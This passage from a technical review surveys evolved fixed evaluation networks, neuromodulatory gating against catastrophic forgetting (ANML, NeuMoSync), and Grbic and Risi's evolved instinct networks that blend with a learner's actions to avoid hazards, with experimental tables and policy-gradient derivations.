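The action network is the one that learns. An agent inherits this network's starting weights, and learning changes them throughout the agent's life. The network's two outputs give the probabilities of two binary digits, which together encode a move north, east, south or west. The evaluation network takes the same inputs and outputs a single number, E, that represents how good the situation is. The agent also inherits this network's weights, but they stay fixed for life, so E is an innate evaluation.

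Learning proceeds as follows:

1. The agent moves, and the evaluation network scores the new situation as Eₜ.
2. The program subtracts the score of the previous situation: r = Eₜ − Eₜ₋₁.
3. If r is positive, the program adjusts the action network so that the same inputs are more likely to produce the same move. If r is negative, it trains the network towards the opposite digits.
4. The program repeats the adjustment up to 20 times. It stops early once the network repeats a successful move or replaces a failed one.

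Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo write a closely related rule as

Δθ = α · sign(r) · ∇ log f_θ(a | x)

where α is the learning rate, x the inputs and a the move. This is the policy gradient with +1 or −1 in place of the estimated reward to come. The agent therefore learns only from the immediate effect of each move, and a disastrous drop in E changes the weights no more than a trivial one.

Suppose a plant lies three cells to the north. The input for "plant to the north" is 1 for an adjacent plant and falls steadily to 0.5 for one four cells away, so it is now 0.67. A step north raises it to 0.83. If the evaluation network has a positive weight on that input, the step raises E, and the agent becomes more likely to walk north when it sees a plant there. The network also needs a positive weight on energy. Eating the plant removes it from view, so without that weight eating would lower E and count as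 a failure.

### Which populations survived

Ackley and Littman compared populations that both evolved and learned with populations that did only one of these, and with two controls, agents with fixed random weights and agents that wandered at random. Evolution and learning together produced populations that survived to the end of the simulation more often than either did alone. Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo point out that the original paper gives no confidence intervals or significance tests, so they repeated the comparison with 4,000 trials per kind of population. A trial ended when every agent had died, or after 2,000 steps. They also tried a version that replaced both networks with short lists of soft if-then rules.

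| Population | Networks: mean survival (steps) | Networks: trials that reached 2,000 steps | Rule lists: mean survival (steps) | Rule lists: trials that reached 2,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evolution and learning | 1,075 | 12.0% | 1,277 | 22.6% |
| Learning alone | 1,015 | 8.7% | 1,149 | 13.8% |
| Evolution alone | 837 | 2.3% | 1,013 | 6.4% |
| Fixed random weights | 905 | 3.3% | – | – |
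| Random walk | 864 | 3.3% | – | – |

The results matched the original ranking, including Ackley and Littman's finding that learning alone outlasts evolution alone. Surprisingly, networks with evolution alone did worse than agents that wandered at random. The gap of 27 steps is nearly four standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Evolution probably has too few generations in 2,000 steps to repair the damage from mutations.

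Learning helped even without evolution, when the evaluation networks had random weights. A random evaluation is more likely to be right than random behaviour is. An evaluation network needs a positive weight on each of four inputs to value plants in all four directions, and this happens by chance 1 time in 16. An action network needs the right sign on eight weights to walk towards plants in all four directions, because each of those inputs feeds two outputs. This happens by chance 1 time in 256. The count is rough, but it illustrates the main attraction of a fixed evaluation, which is that specifying what is good takes far fewer numbers than specifying what to do about it.

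The inherited part contributed less than the choice between a network and a rule list as the learner. Adding evolution to learning helped the networks last 61 steps longer, while replacing the networks with rule lists added 202 steps. Rule lists that only learned also outlasted networks that both learned and evolved.

### When an evaluation drifts

Ackley and Littman also let one well-adapted population run far beyond the original time limit. It did well for a long time but eventually died out. The changes they describe took millions of steps, so the 2026 trials, which stopped at 2,000 steps, can't confirm or refute them.

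One change was the Baldwin effect. At first, agents had to learn to approach plants, guided by an evaluation that scored plants as good. Over the generations, this behaviour became part of the action network's starting weights. Ackley and Littman also describe an effect called shielding, in which well-adapted inherited actions protect a badly adapted evaluation from selection. If agents are born avoiding carnivores, they survive whether or not their evaluation network scores carnivores as bad. A mutation that spoils this score does them little harm, so selection no longer removes it, and after enough mutations the evaluation may score carnivores as good.

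An agent with such an evaluation ought to unlearn its caution, because each step away from a carnivore would lower E and be punished as a failure. The speed of unlearning depends on how strongly the inherited weights determine the action. Under the rule above, punishing a habitual output changes its weights in proportion to the probability of the opposite output. If that probability is 0.1%, the change is 500 times smaller than when both outputs are equally likely. Very large starting weights can therefore behave almost like fixed ones, but enough encounters with carnivores would weaken the habit, and the agent would then learn to approach them.

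The same fault would appear immediately if an engineer copied the evaluation into a new agent with random starting weights. The original population's good behaviour is therefore poor evidence that its evaluation is sound. A better test is to train a new learner with the evaluation and observe what it learns to do.

Griffioen, Smit and Eiben (2008) simulated a population that died out with evolution alone but survived when individuals could also learn. However, learning also hid badly adapted agents from selection, and it worked against evolution until the researchers built in a reward for mating that was always positive. This is probably because mating benefits an agent's descendants but not the agent itself, so an agent that learns only from what happens to it has no reason to mate.

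### Where accurate evaluations evolve

Batali and Grundy point out that the task of Ackley and Littman's evaluation network was easy because its inputs included health and energy, which determine which agents die and which reproduce. Batali and Grundy wanted to know whether an evaluation could evolve from inputs that don't include such quantities.

Their worlds have just 16 numbered states. The agent receives the number of its current state as four binary digits and picks one of four actions, which takes it to a state worth −1, 0 or +1 in fitness. It never receives these fitness values, so its evaluation can reflect them only if selection has made it do so. The three worlds differ in their rules:

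- In *count-flip*, each action flips one of the four digits, and fitness depends on how many digits are 1.
- In *mod-inc*, the action moves the agent forward by zero to three states, and fitness depends on the remainder when the state number is divided by 3.
- In *small-world*, the action moves the agent forward by one to three states, and fitness depends on the last two digits.

Batali and Grundy compared three ways of choosing an action, each with and without learning. In the direct design, a network outputs the action, as in Ackley and Littman's agents. In the prediction design, a network estimates a score for every action, and the agent takes the action with the highest score. In the model design, one network predicts the state each action leads to, and an evaluation network scores the predicted state. In agents that could learn, the evaluation network stayed fixed for life.

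Each population had 60 agents, and the researchers ran every combination of design and world ten times. An agent's score was the average over all its actions from birth, so time spent learning counted against it. The table shows average scores after 200 generations, first without learning and then with 500 passes through the states.

| How the agent chooses | count-flip | mod-inc | small-world |
|---|---|---|---|
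| Direct | 0.685 / 0.627 | 0.447 / 0.499 | 0.441 / 0.632 |
| Prediction | 0.771 / 0.616 | 0.594 / 0.430 | 0.536 / 0.545 |
| Model | 0.534 / 0.479 | 0.333 / 0.294 | 0.383 / 0.545 |

Learning brought a reliable improvement only in small-world, and only for the direct and model designs. The most accurate evaluations also evolved in small-world. In the direct design, the correlation between an agent's evaluation and the true fitness of the states rose to just over 0.7 in small-world, but levelled off near 0.4 in mod-inc and 0.25 in count-flip.

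Batali and Grundy explain this by how a fixed evaluation divides the work. Evolution has to discover which states are good, and learning has to discover which actions lead to them. The division helps if the two parts are easier separately than together. In small-world, states with similar digits tend to have similar fitness, and different actions tend to lead to similar states, so a network can generalise about both. In the other two worlds both parts are hard, and evolving the actions directly works at least as well.

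The experiments also test shielding fairly directly. In the prediction design with 100 passes of learning, evaluations in count-flip and mod-inc were hardly better than chance. Batali and Grundy then gave the prediction network random weights at every birth, so agents could no longer inherit good actions. Performance fell sharply, but the evaluations became more accurate. Selection improves an evaluation when survival depends on it, and inherited actions reduce that dependence. In the direct design, however, the same change left the evaluations about as accurate as before.

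An evolved evaluation may be reliable only for the states it has to score. In one agent that used the model design in small-world, the evaluation network gave states 0 and 4 scores of 0.004 and 0.002, although both are among the best states. This did no harm because the model network almost always set the first digit of its prediction to 1, so the evaluation network did not have to score states below 8. With a more accurate model network, the evaluation would have misled the agent about half of the states.

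### Why the best reward can differ from fitness

Satinder Singh, Richard Lewis, Andrew Barto and colleagues have studied the choice of reward as a problem in its own right, known as the optimal reward problem. It asks which reward, given to a particular learner, leads to the most fitness:

r* = argmaxᵣ E[ F(h) ]

Here h is the agent's life when it learns from reward r, F(h) is the fitness of that life, and E averages over the worlds the agent might face and over chance. Fitness is one candidate for r. No other reward could do better for a learner with unlimited experience and foresight, but another reward may do better than fitness for a limited learner.

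Suppose an agent starts at the left end of a corridor, with food ten steps to its right. It can step left or right, but a step left from the left end leaves it where it is. After each meal it returns to the left end. Its fitness is the number of meals it eats, and like Ackley and Littman's agents, it learns only from the immediate effect of a move. If its reward is fitness, it learns to step right from the cell next to the food, because only that move brings a meal. In every other cell neither move earns a reward, so it keeps moving at random. It takes 90 steps on average to reach the cell next to the food and one more to eat. If it is also rewarded for getting closer to the food, it learns to walk straight there and eats every 10 steps. The added reward yields about nine times as many meals, even though being close to food does not itself add to fitness.

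Batali and Grundy found that the evaluations that evolved in their worlds departed from fitness. Their direct learner checks only whether the evaluation exceeds 0.5, so it cannot distinguish all three fitness values. From state 12 of small-world, two of the four actions lead to a state worth −1 and two lead to states worth 0. If the evaluation exceeded 0.5 only for states worth +1, all four actions would count as failures, and the agent would have no reason to avoid the harmful ones. One evolved evaluation gave state 14, which is worth 0, a score of 0.745. This trained the agent to go there from state 12 and so avoid harm.

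Batali and Grundy conclude that such distortions often make behaviour more adaptive, but they also lost this agent some points. It overvalued states 10 and 14, and went to them from states 7 and 11 when it could have reached a state worth +1. Taking its most likely action once from each of the 16 states, the trained agent earns 10 points and never enters a harmful state. An agent whose evaluation rewarded only the +1 states, and which acted at random wherever no action led to one, would on average earn 10.5 points but enter a harmful state 1.5 times. On this estimate, the distortion kept the agent out of harmful states but slightly lowered its fitness.

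### Evolved critics and changing rewards

Many current methods of reinforcement learning also use two networks, an actor that chooses actions and a critic that judges them. The critic normally learns alongside the actor. It adjusts its score for an action to equal the reward just received plus the discounted score of the best next action, a relation known as the Bellman equation. In *Reinforcement learning beyond the Bellman equation*, Leite, Candadai and Izquierdo instead evolved the critic and kept it fixed while the actor learned.

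The task was to balance a pendulum upright by applying a turning force. In every generation, 160 critics each trained an actor for 50 episodes, or attempts at the task. The actors adjusted their weights to raise the critic's score and received no reward from the environment. The program then tested the trained actors, kept the critics that had trained the best eight, and filled the next generation with mutated copies of those critics. The baseline was DDPG, a standard method in which the critic learns by the Bellman equation.

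Both methods produced critics that could train an actor to do the task. Leite and colleagues then used the finished critics to train new actors with random initial weights. A perfect controller would score about −130 on average. After 50 episodes, new actors of the original size averaged −260 with evolved critics and −339 with DDPG critics, but this difference was not statistically significant. Much smaller actors did significantly better with DDPG critics after 50 episodes, and the smallest scored −1,130 with them and −1,347 with evolved critics. After long training, no significant difference remained for any size of actor. A fixed critic can thus replace the environment's reward during an actor's life, but evolving one took 8,000 training episodes per generation, while a DDPG actor and critic learned together in 5,000 episodes in total.

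The evolved critics also differed widely from one another and from the DDPG critics, even though they gave the actors similar training signals. This is possible because an actor responds only to how the score changes with the action, so adding a quantity that depends only on the state changes the scores but not the training signal. Engineers can therefore learn more about what an evolved critic reinforces from the direction in which it changes the actor's behaviour than from its scores.

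In another group of methods, evolution designs an evaluation that learning can overwrite. The textbook chapter *Synergies with Reinforcement Learning* describes NEAT+Q, which evolves the structure and starting weights of a network that estimates long-term reward. Reinforcement learning then changes those weights during the agent's life. On two standard tasks, NEAT+Q did significantly better than evolution alone. But the environment must still supply the reward, and nothing prevents learning from overwriting the evolved evaluation.

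A fixed evaluation has the opposite weakness, because it still rewards the same things after the world changes. *Continuously evolving rewards in an open-ended environment* (2024) presents a method that lets simulated creatures revise their own reward function as they learn. The creatures gave up a behaviour that their original reward favoured but that had become harmful, and they responded appropriately to new items in their environment. Batali and Grundy's argument about the chain of evaluations still applies, since some rule has to determine which revisions count as improvements. That rule is now the innate part, and a designer can no longer infer the agent's future goals from its initial reward.

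### Harm during early learning

A fixed evaluation keeps experience from changing the scores an agent learns from. The agent must still learn its habits from experience, and in Ackley and Littman's design, the evaluation network scores a situation only after the agent has entered it.

The direct learner from small-world had its complete evaluation at birth, but before training its most likely action led to a harmful state from 4 of the 16 states. Only learning reduced that number to zero. The agent could learn from these mistakes because a harmful state only lowered its score, whereas a fatal first mistake, such as falling off a cliff, would have left it no chance to learn. Ackley and Littman's agents could also survive some mistakes, since in the rebuilt version an agent in full health survives nine attacks by a carnivore.

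A well-designed evaluation can reduce accidents by falling before the agent is harmed. If E falls as soon as an agent moves closer to a carnivore, the agent can learn to keep away before the carnivore reaches it. This works only for hazards the agent can sense from a distance, and it doesn't prevent the first step towards them.

The model design comes closest to preventing a harmful action because it scores the predicted result before the agent acts, but the agent first has to learn to predict. In state 2 of small-world, two of the four actions lead to a harmful state. Before training, one evolved agent's model predicted the same result for all four, so the agent entered the harmful state about half the time. After 100 passes through the world, the model still failed to rule out one of the two harmful actions. A network that corrects the learner's actions directly, like Grbic and Risi's instinct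 network, can intervene from the first step because it doesn't depend on anything the agent has yet to learn.

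## A fixed network that gates what the learner activates and changes

An innate evaluation determines whether a learner should change its behaviour, but not which weights store the change. This matters when an agent learns several tasks in sequence, because training on a new task alters weights that the network also uses for earlier ones, and so can erase what it learned before. *The stability-plasticity dilemma* attributes this problem, called catastrophic forgetting, to overlap between the units that store different pieces of knowledge. A standard network spreads each piece over many shared units, and it forgets less if different inputs use different units. A fixed network can reduce the overlap by controlling which units of the learning network respond to each input.

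### Neuromodulation in brains

The biological model is neuromodulation. Neuromodulators are chemicals, such as dopamine, acetylcholine, noradrenaline and serotonin, that change how readily neurons fire and how much the connections between them can change. *Exploring Neuromodulation for Dynamic Learning* explains that they act over wider areas and for longer than ordinary signals between neurons. In adult rats, for example, neurons in the auditory cortex retune towards a repeated tone if researchers stimulate a brain region that supplies acetylcholine while playing it, but not if they only repeat the tone.

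Pedrosa and Clopath (2017), in *The Role of Neuromodulators in Cortical Plasticity. A Computational Perspective*, describe this experiment and ask whether it matters if a neuromodulator raises the learning rate or the activity. In their simulated neuron, a higher learning rate only sharpened the neuron's preference for certain inputs, while higher activity could sharpen or broaden it. They differed even though they seem interchangeable in simple learning rules, where the change in a connection is the learning rate multiplied by the activity. Engineers have built artificial versions of both kinds of modulation.

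### Signals that scale the learning rate

Soltoggio, Bullinaria and colleagues (2008), in *Evolutionary advantages of neuromodulated plasticity in dynamic, reward-based scenarios*, evolved networks with ordinary neurons and modulatory neurons. A modulatory neuron does not excite or inhibit its target. It controls how fast the target's incoming connections learn:

Δw = tanh(m/2) · η · (A·x·y + B·x + C·y + D)

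Here x is the sending neuron's output, y is the receiving neuron's output, and m is the total modulatory signal the receiving neuron gets. If m is 0, the weight does not change. Evolution set the wiring, the starting weights, the learning rate η and the four constants A to D.

The networks controlled agents in a T-shaped maze. On each trip the agent walked up the corridor, turned left or right, collected a reward of 1.0 or 0.2, and had to return home. After about 50 trips the large reward moved, so the agent had to notice the change and search again. A harder maze had two successive turns and four ends.

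Soltoggio and colleagues ran evolution 50 times for each of three kinds of network. Networks with fixed weights did worst in both mazes. Networks whose connections learned all the time did far better. Adding modulation improved on this only a little in the simple maze but considerably in the harder one, where the modulated networks came close to the best possible average of 195.2 points in 200 trips. That score allows for only six trips to a small reward.

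The learning rule in one of the successful networks suggests why. It could change a weight by up to 36 in a single step, although weights at birth lie between −10 and 10. A rule that can make such large changes probably works only because the modulatory neurons keep it switched off most of the time.

When the researchers disabled modulation in networks that had evolved with it, the agents still walked along corridors without crashing, but most could turn in only one direction and none could learn where the large reward was. These networks did worse than those that had evolved without modulation. Evolution had fitted the rest of the network to the modulatory neurons, so a designer could not treat them as optional.

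The learning rule stays the same for life, but these modulatory neurons are not strictly fixed, because their own incoming weights can change if they receive modulatory signals.

In *Diffusion-based neuromodulation can eliminate catastrophic forgetting in simple neural networks*, Velez and Clune (2017) applied a similar mechanism directly to the problem of forgetting. They simulated chemicals that spread through a network and raise or lower learning in whole regions, so that the network could learn different tasks in different regions.

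### Why gating an activation also gates learning

Even when old weights are protected from change, the skills they store can still interfere with each other when the agent acts. In *Learning to Continually Learn*, Beaulieu, Frati and colleagues (2020) give the example of an agent that has learned chess and cycling in separate parts of its network. Training one skill cannot damage the other, but if both parts send commands to the muscles at the same time, the agent will do both badly. They therefore gate the learner's activations, which also affects learning.

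A single weight is enough to show how. Suppose a unit has activation h, a gate multiplies it by g, and a weight w carries the result to the output:

y = w · g · h

If the correct output is t and the network minimises ½(y − t)², gradient descent with learning rate η changes the weight by

Δw = −η · (y − t) · g · h

The gate appears in both formulas. If h = 2, w = 0.5, t = 3 and η = 0.1, then with the gate fully open (g = 1), the output is 1 and the weight rises by 0.4. With g = 0.1, the output is 0.1 and the weight rises by only 0.058, even though the error is larger. With g = 0, the unit contributes nothing and its weight does not change. Weights before the gate also change less, because the error signal passes back through the gate to reach them. Beaulieu and colleagues call the effect on the output selective activation and the effect on the weights selective plasticity.

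The example can also measure forgetting. If the network trains on image A, its output for an earlier image B changes by

Δy_B = −η · (y_A − t_A) · (g_A · h_A) · (g_B · h_B)

For an error of a given size, this disturbance is a hundred times smaller when both gates are at 0.1 than when both are open. A signal that scaled only the learning rate for image A by 0.1 would make it only ten times smaller. In a full network, the disturbance is a sum over many units, and it is small if few units have open gates for both images.

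### ANML step by step

Beaulieu and colleagues built such a gate into ANML (A Neuromodulated Meta-Learning Algorithm). ANML is an image classifier rather than an acting agent. It identifies handwritten characters in images from Omniglot, a dataset with 20 images of each of 1,623 characters from many alphabets.

ANML consists of two networks that receive the same image. The learning network, which the paper calls the prediction network, turns the image into a long list of activations. The gating network outputs one number between 0 and 1 for each activation. ANML multiplies each activation by its number, and the prediction network's final layer turns the results into an answer. Because of the limited range of these numbers, the gating network can weaken an activation but cannot strengthen or reverse it.

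The outer loop used 963 characters and repeated the following steps 20,000 times:

1. It copied the learning network's starting weights and picked one character.
2. In the copy, it replaced the output weights for that character with random ones.
3. The copy trained on 20 images of the character, one at a time, while the gating network stayed fixed.
4. The program measured the copy's errors on those 20 images and on 64 images drawn at random from all 963 characters.
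5. It calculated how a small change to each starting weight, and to each weight of the gating network, would have altered those errors. It then adjusted both networks to reduce them.

A system that learns the new character by overwriting old ones scores badly on the random images in step 4, so the outer loop favours gates and starting weights that limit forgetting.

This outer loop uses gradient descent rather than evolution. Step 5 traces the errors back through all 20 training steps, which requires every step to be a smooth calculation. Evolution doesn't require this, but it has to try many variants to find the changes that a gradient gives directly. If the system's life begins with the test, the gating network is still innate in all three senses, like an instinct network.

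### Learning 600 characters in a row

For the test, ANML learned 600 characters it had never seen. It received 15 images of each character, one at a time and each only once, and updated its weights after each one. It made 9,000 updates in total, 8,985 of them after the last image of the first character. Only the weights in the final layer of the learning network could change, about 2 million of the system's 6 million. Beaulieu and colleagues then tested it on five new images of each character.

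They compared it with Online-aware Meta-Learning (OML), an earlier method by Javed and White that has no separate gating network. The original OML retrains its last two layers during the test, so the researchers also tried a version that retrains only the last one. They gave each system the same images in shuffled order as well. Shuffling removes the main cause of forgetting, so the loss in the last column estimates how much each system forgot.

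| Method | Weights that learn in the test | Accuracy on new images | Loss relative to shuffled training |
|---|---|---|---|
| ANML | about 2 million | 63.8% | 10% |
| OML, last two layers | about 3 million | 18.2% | 70% |
| OML, last layer only | about 1 million | 44.2% | 27% |

ANML reached 71% with shuffled images, so learning in sequence lowered its accuracy by only about seven points. From the losses in the table, the better version of OML appears to have reached about 61% with shuffled images. ANML therefore led by about ten points even when there was little to forget. That is about half of its lead in the sequential test, so forgetting explains only part of that lead.

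The gates separated the images by leaving fewer units active for each one. Beaulieu and colleagues counted a unit as active if its activation exceeded 0.01. On average, 52.77% of the units in the gated layer were active before gating and 5.9% afterwards. If two images activated unrelated sets of units, both would activate about 28% of the layer's units before gating and about 0.35% afterwards. Every unit was still active for at least some of the characters.

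The researchers also tested how well the learning network's activations distinguished the characters by giving each image the label of its nearest neighbours. The label was correct for 57% of images before gating and 81.1% after. Using the gate values alone, it was correct for 70.9%.

Sparse activity cannot be the whole explanation, however, because OML had only 3.89% of its units active and forgot far more.

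Freezing the gating network helped ANML retain what it had learned, but freezing the early layers of the learning network helped much more. When the researchers let the whole learning network change during the test and kept only the gating network fixed, accuracy fell from 63.8% to 31.5%. When the last layer of the gating network could change too, accuracy fell further, to 24.7%.

### How much of the gain comes from gating

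ANML differed from OML in more than its gates. It also had fewer layers, used a normalisation step that made OML perform worse, and let its whole learning network change in the inner loop. Isolating the gates' effect required removing them and keeping everything else the same.

Four researchers, three of whom had worked on ANML, did this in *Reset It and Forget It* (Frati, Traft and colleagues, 2023). They also removed the random resetting of output weights in step 2, which the makers of OML had considered inessential. The table gives the accuracy after 600 characters.

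| | With gating network | Without gating network |
|---|---|---|
| Output weights reset in the outer loop | 67.0% | 67.6% |
| No resetting | 41.5% | 42.2% |

Removing the gates made no real difference, but removing the resets lowered performance by about 25 points. An ordinary network trained on shuffled images, with no gates, resets or outer loop, reached 42.0%, so without resetting, neither the gates nor the computationally demanding gradients through 20 training steps helped. The gradients did help with resetting, since the same ordinary network with resets reached only 56.4%.

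Frati and colleagues attribute the effect to what the early layers learn. After a reset, the network has to connect its existing features to random output weights, and the error signal changes the features so that they are easier to connect after the next reset. Every character in the test is new and starts with random output weights, so the test recreates the situation that followed each reset in training.

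This result undermines ANML as evidence for gating. The gates work as Beaulieu and colleagues intended, but a network of the same design can apparently learn features that need no gates. Networks trained with OML had already become sparse without gates. The result is limited to one dataset of simple characters, because Frati and colleagues did not run the gated version on their natural images. It is also unclear whether gates would help a learner whose features are poor or whose early layers must keep changing, though the available evidence on the second case is unfavourable. When every layer could learn during the test, the ungated network reached 40.3% and the gated one 25.3%, but the gating network was no longer fixed either.

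### Gates that read the task and gates that learn

ANML's gates depend only on the current image. An earlier method by Masse, Grant and Freedman used an external signal that identified the task and gave each task its own randomly chosen, partly separate set of units. This protects old tasks well, but it requires a task label, which a robot at work rarely gets.

Gates that depend only on the image have a different weakness, which appears in a recent comparison. Razavi Rohani, Khajavi and colleagues (2026), in *NeuMoSync*, built a controller that modulates every neuron of a network but is not fixed. It keeps learning together with the network it controls. For each neuron i, it combines the current weights θ with a slowly changing average of past weights φ:

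wᵢ = a · θᵢ + b · φᵢ

The controller sets a and b based on the current input and a summary of the neurons' recent activity. It also sets the shape of each neuron's response and adds an offset to the neuron's output. When a new task begins, the magnitude of a drops sharply, which temporarily reduces the influence of the current weights.

The researchers compared NeuMoSync with ANML on six series of image tasks. The accuracies below measure how well each system learned each task as it arrived, rather than how much it remembered afterwards.

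| What changes from task to task | ANML | NeuMoSync |
|---|---|---|
| Random labels for digits (MNIST) | 12.34% | 58.67% |
| Random labels for photographs (CIFAR-10) | 14.27% | 64.74% |
| Class names swapped (CIFAR-10) | 30.41% | 92.84% |
| Pixels rearranged (MNIST) | 47.23% | 74.36% |
| New classes (CIFAR-100) | 80.05% | 78.68% |
| New classes (Tiny ImageNet) | 88.18% | 86.37% |

ANML performs competitively when each task brings new classes, which is what its outer loop trained it for, but very badly when the same images get new labels. A fixed gate that receives only the image opens the same units for that image every time, so the new label has to overwrite the old one in those units. This is probably not the only reason for the gap, since the two systems differ in many other ways, but it shows that gates fixed in advance can separate only what looked different in the outer loop.

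NeuMoSync does not keep the modulating network fixed. Razavi Rohani and colleagues designed it mainly to keep a network able to learn. It does not prevent forgetting by itself, so they add a replay buffer, a store of old examples that the network continues to practise. Holla, Yannakoudakis and colleagues (2020) also added occasional replay when they adapted both ANML and OML to the language model BERT in *Meta-Learning with Sparse Experience Replay for Lifelong Language Learning*. They singled out the OML version, which has no gates, as an efficient way to learn a series of language tasks.

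The best recent support for gating comes from memory retrieval rather than learning. *Neuromodulation-inspired gated associative memory networks* (2025) studies networks that store patterns and later complete them from fragments. Such networks normally fail abruptly when they hold too many patterns, but gates that respond to the network's own activity let it recall patterns beyond the usual limit. All connections stay fixed after storage, so the benefit must come from selective activation rather than selective plasticity.

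Gating has also helped evolved agents. In *Behavioural Plasticity Can Help Evolving Agents in Dynamic Environments*, Barnes, Ekárt and colleagues modulated the signals that pass through their agents' networks. The agents did better in changing environments, but their evolution became much more volatile.

### What a gate can do about hazards

None of these experiments measured safety. ANML's outer loop penalised errors in classifying characters, which are harmless. Beaulieu and colleagues list safe exploration among the problems meta-learning might help to solve, but they did not attempt it and left tests on reinforcement learning to future work.

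Better retention could still make an agent safer indirectly. An agent that has learned from an accident to avoid a machine's moving arm may lose that habit while practising something unrelated, and then need another accident to relearn it. Gates that keep the two skills in different units would reduce this risk. They would not prevent the first accident, because they can only protect a habit the agent already has.

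A gate inside the network is also poorly placed to stop a dangerous movement. Setting activations to zero does not necessarily produce a safe action, since a zero output may mean "keep going" rather than "stop". And the gate cannot reduce the exploration noise that carries the robot in the maze over the edge, because the agent adds that noise to the network's output. To prevent the fall, a fixed part has to weaken the noisy movement itself, for instance by mixing it with another action according to a modulation value.

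## An evolved network that corrects the learner's actions

Grbic and Risi built agents that mix actions in this way and called them Meta-Learned Instinctual Networks (MLIN). In each agent, a learning network outputs a movement, and an instinct network determines how much of that movement the agent carries out and what replaces the rest.

### How the two actions mix

The agents move across a flat surface, so every action consists of two numbers, a step along the x-axis and a step along the y-axis. The learning network outputs a mean step, and the agent adds random noise to get the proposal, a_p. Meanwhile, the instinct network outputs an action of its own, a_i, and two modulation values, s, one for each axis. The agent carries out the mixture

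a_f = s ⊙ a_p + (1 − s) ⊙ a_i

where ⊙ stands for multiplying entry by entry. Grbic and Risi call s the "suppression signal", which is misleading, because s suppresses the proposal when it is low. At s = 1 the proposal passes unchanged, and at s = 0 the instinct's action replaces it.

Suppose the learning network's proposal is (0.08, −0.02), the modulation values are (0.2, 0.9), and the instinct's action is (−0.10, 0). The agent then moves 0.2 × 0.08 + 0.8 × (−0.10) = −0.064 along the x-axis and 0.9 × (−0.02) + 0.1 × 0 = −0.018 along the y-axis. The proposed step to the right becomes a step to the left, while the movement along the y-axis hardly changes.

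The noise is part of the proposal, so a low modulation value also reduces the noise. The robot in the maze was two standard deviations from the edge, so each step had about a 1 in 44 chance of carrying it over. If an instinct network sets the sideways modulation value to 0.5 and its own sideways action to zero, the noise is halved, which puts the edge four standard deviations away and lowers the chance to about 1 in 32,000.

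The mixture also limits what the instinct can do, because the executed step along each axis lies between the proposal and the instinct's action. If the learning network proposes a full step of 0.1 towards a hazard and the instinct's action is a full step back, the agent moves 0.1 × (2s − 1) towards the hazard, so it retreats only if s is below 0.5.

Both networks receive the same ten inputs: the agent's two coordinates and the readings of eight range-finders that detect nearby hazards. The instinct network does not receive the proposal and has no memory. It has two hidden layers of 100 units and about 11,600 weights, slightly more than the part of the learning network that chooses actions.

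### Four goals and four hazards

Grbic and Risi adapted their task from *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks* (2017), which tested how fast a simulated agent could learn to reach a random point in a square. They replaced the random goals with four fixed ones, at (±0.45, ±0.45), and added four hazardous areas that lengthen the route to the goals. The agent starts at the centre and moves at most 0.1 along each axis per step. An attempt ends when the agent comes within 0.01 of the goal or after 20 steps.

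None of the agent's ten inputs gives the goal's location, so the agent has to learn it from the reward. At each step, the reward is minus the agent's distance from the goal, with a further −10 if the agent is in a hazard. If the agent could sense the goal, a fixed policy could reach all four goals without any learning.

An agent that never moves stays 0.636 from its goal and scores −12.7 over a 20-step attempt. An agent that walked straight to the goal at full speed, with no hazards in the way, would score about −1.1. A single step in a hazard lowers the score almost as much as standing still for a whole attempt.

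### One generation of evolution

A genome contains the starting weights of the learning network, the size of its noise, its learning rate, and all the weights of the instinct network. Each generation has 480 genomes. For each one, the program does the following:

1. It builds an agent from the genome and selects one of the four goals.
2. The agent makes noisy attempts, returning to the centre after each one, until it has taken 2,000 steps. The program adds up the penalties for violations.
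3. The program uses the 2,000 steps for one update of the learning network with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a version of the policy gradient that limits how far an update can change the policy. The instinct network stays as it was.
4. The agent makes one final attempt without noise. Its reward, together with the penalties from step 2, is the genome's score for that goal.
5. The program discards the updated weights, restores the inherited ones, and moves on to the next goal.

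A genome's fitness is the sum of the four scores. The best 10% of genomes become parents, which do not exchange genes. The program fills the next generation with mutated copies of the parents, plus one unchanged copy of the best genome. It mutates each copy by adding small random numbers to its values. The standard deviation of these numbers starts at 0.01 and slowly shrinks to 0.001.

The scheme of evolving starting weights and discarding what each agent learns comes from *Meta-Learning by the Baldwin Effect* (2018). Grbic and Risi added the instinct network.

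The penalties in step 2 matter as much as the architecture. Because they count towards fitness, selection favours agents that are already careful when they take their first noisy steps.

The size of the penalty also determines what evolves first, because preventing one violation raises a genome's fitness far more than bringing the agent somewhat closer to its goal. In the run that Grbic and Risi illustrate, early agents avoided the hazards but reached none of the goals. Later generations also learned to approach the goals.

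### Why the learning network can still learn

PPO treats the proposal as the action that led to the reward, although the agent carried out the mixture. In the example above, the learning network would get the credit or blame for a step to the right when the agent went left. Grbic and Risi state that the algorithm uses the proposal but do not discuss why learning still works. The explanation below is inferred from the definitions and is not a finding of their paper.

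The instinct network is fixed and responds only to the current observation, so it acts as part of the learning network's environment. It adds its own action to the learning network's and also weakens the learning network's action. Because it always responds the same way to a given observation, the learning network can learn which actions lead to the goal without working out how much of the resulting movement came from the instinct network.

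The policy gradient formula shows this more exactly. Let x stand for the state, and let T give the probability of the next state after an executed action. The probability that an agent makes a particular series of proposals and passes through a particular series of states is

p = p(x₀) · Πₜ f_θ(aₜ | xₜ) · T( xₜ₊₁ | xₜ, s(xₜ) ⊙ aₜ + (1 − s(xₜ)) ⊙ a_i(xₜ) )

where aₜ is the proposal at time t. The learning network's weights, θ, appear only in f_θ. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and differentiating with respect to θ removes every term that does not contain it, including everything about the instinct. What remains is Σₜ ∇ log f_θ(aₜ | xₜ), exactly the expression in the policy gradient. The algorithm therefore needs the probability of the proposal and has no use for the executed action. Inserting the executed action into f_θ would in fact be an error, since the learning network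 did not choose it.

*Residual Policy Learning* (2018) takes the same step in a related design, where a learner adds corrections to the actions of a fixed controller. The fixed controller and the original task together define a new task, which any standard learning algorithm can treat as an ordinary one.

The argument holds only if the instinct stays fixed. If its weights changed during the agent's life, the same proposal in the same place would have different effects at different times, and what the learning network had learned about those effects would become outdated. An instinct with memory would cause a similar problem, because its response would depend on something the learning network does not receive. Removing the instinct also changes the agent's environment, and the learned policy is suited only to the environment with the instinct in it.

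Where the instinct intervenes, it also reduces how much the agent can learn. If the learning network shifts its mean proposal by a small amount δ, the executed step shifts by s · δ, so the effect on the reward is only s times as large. At s = 0.2, the learning signal is a fifth of its normal strength, but the random variation from later steps does not shrink, so measuring the effect takes about 25 times as many samples.

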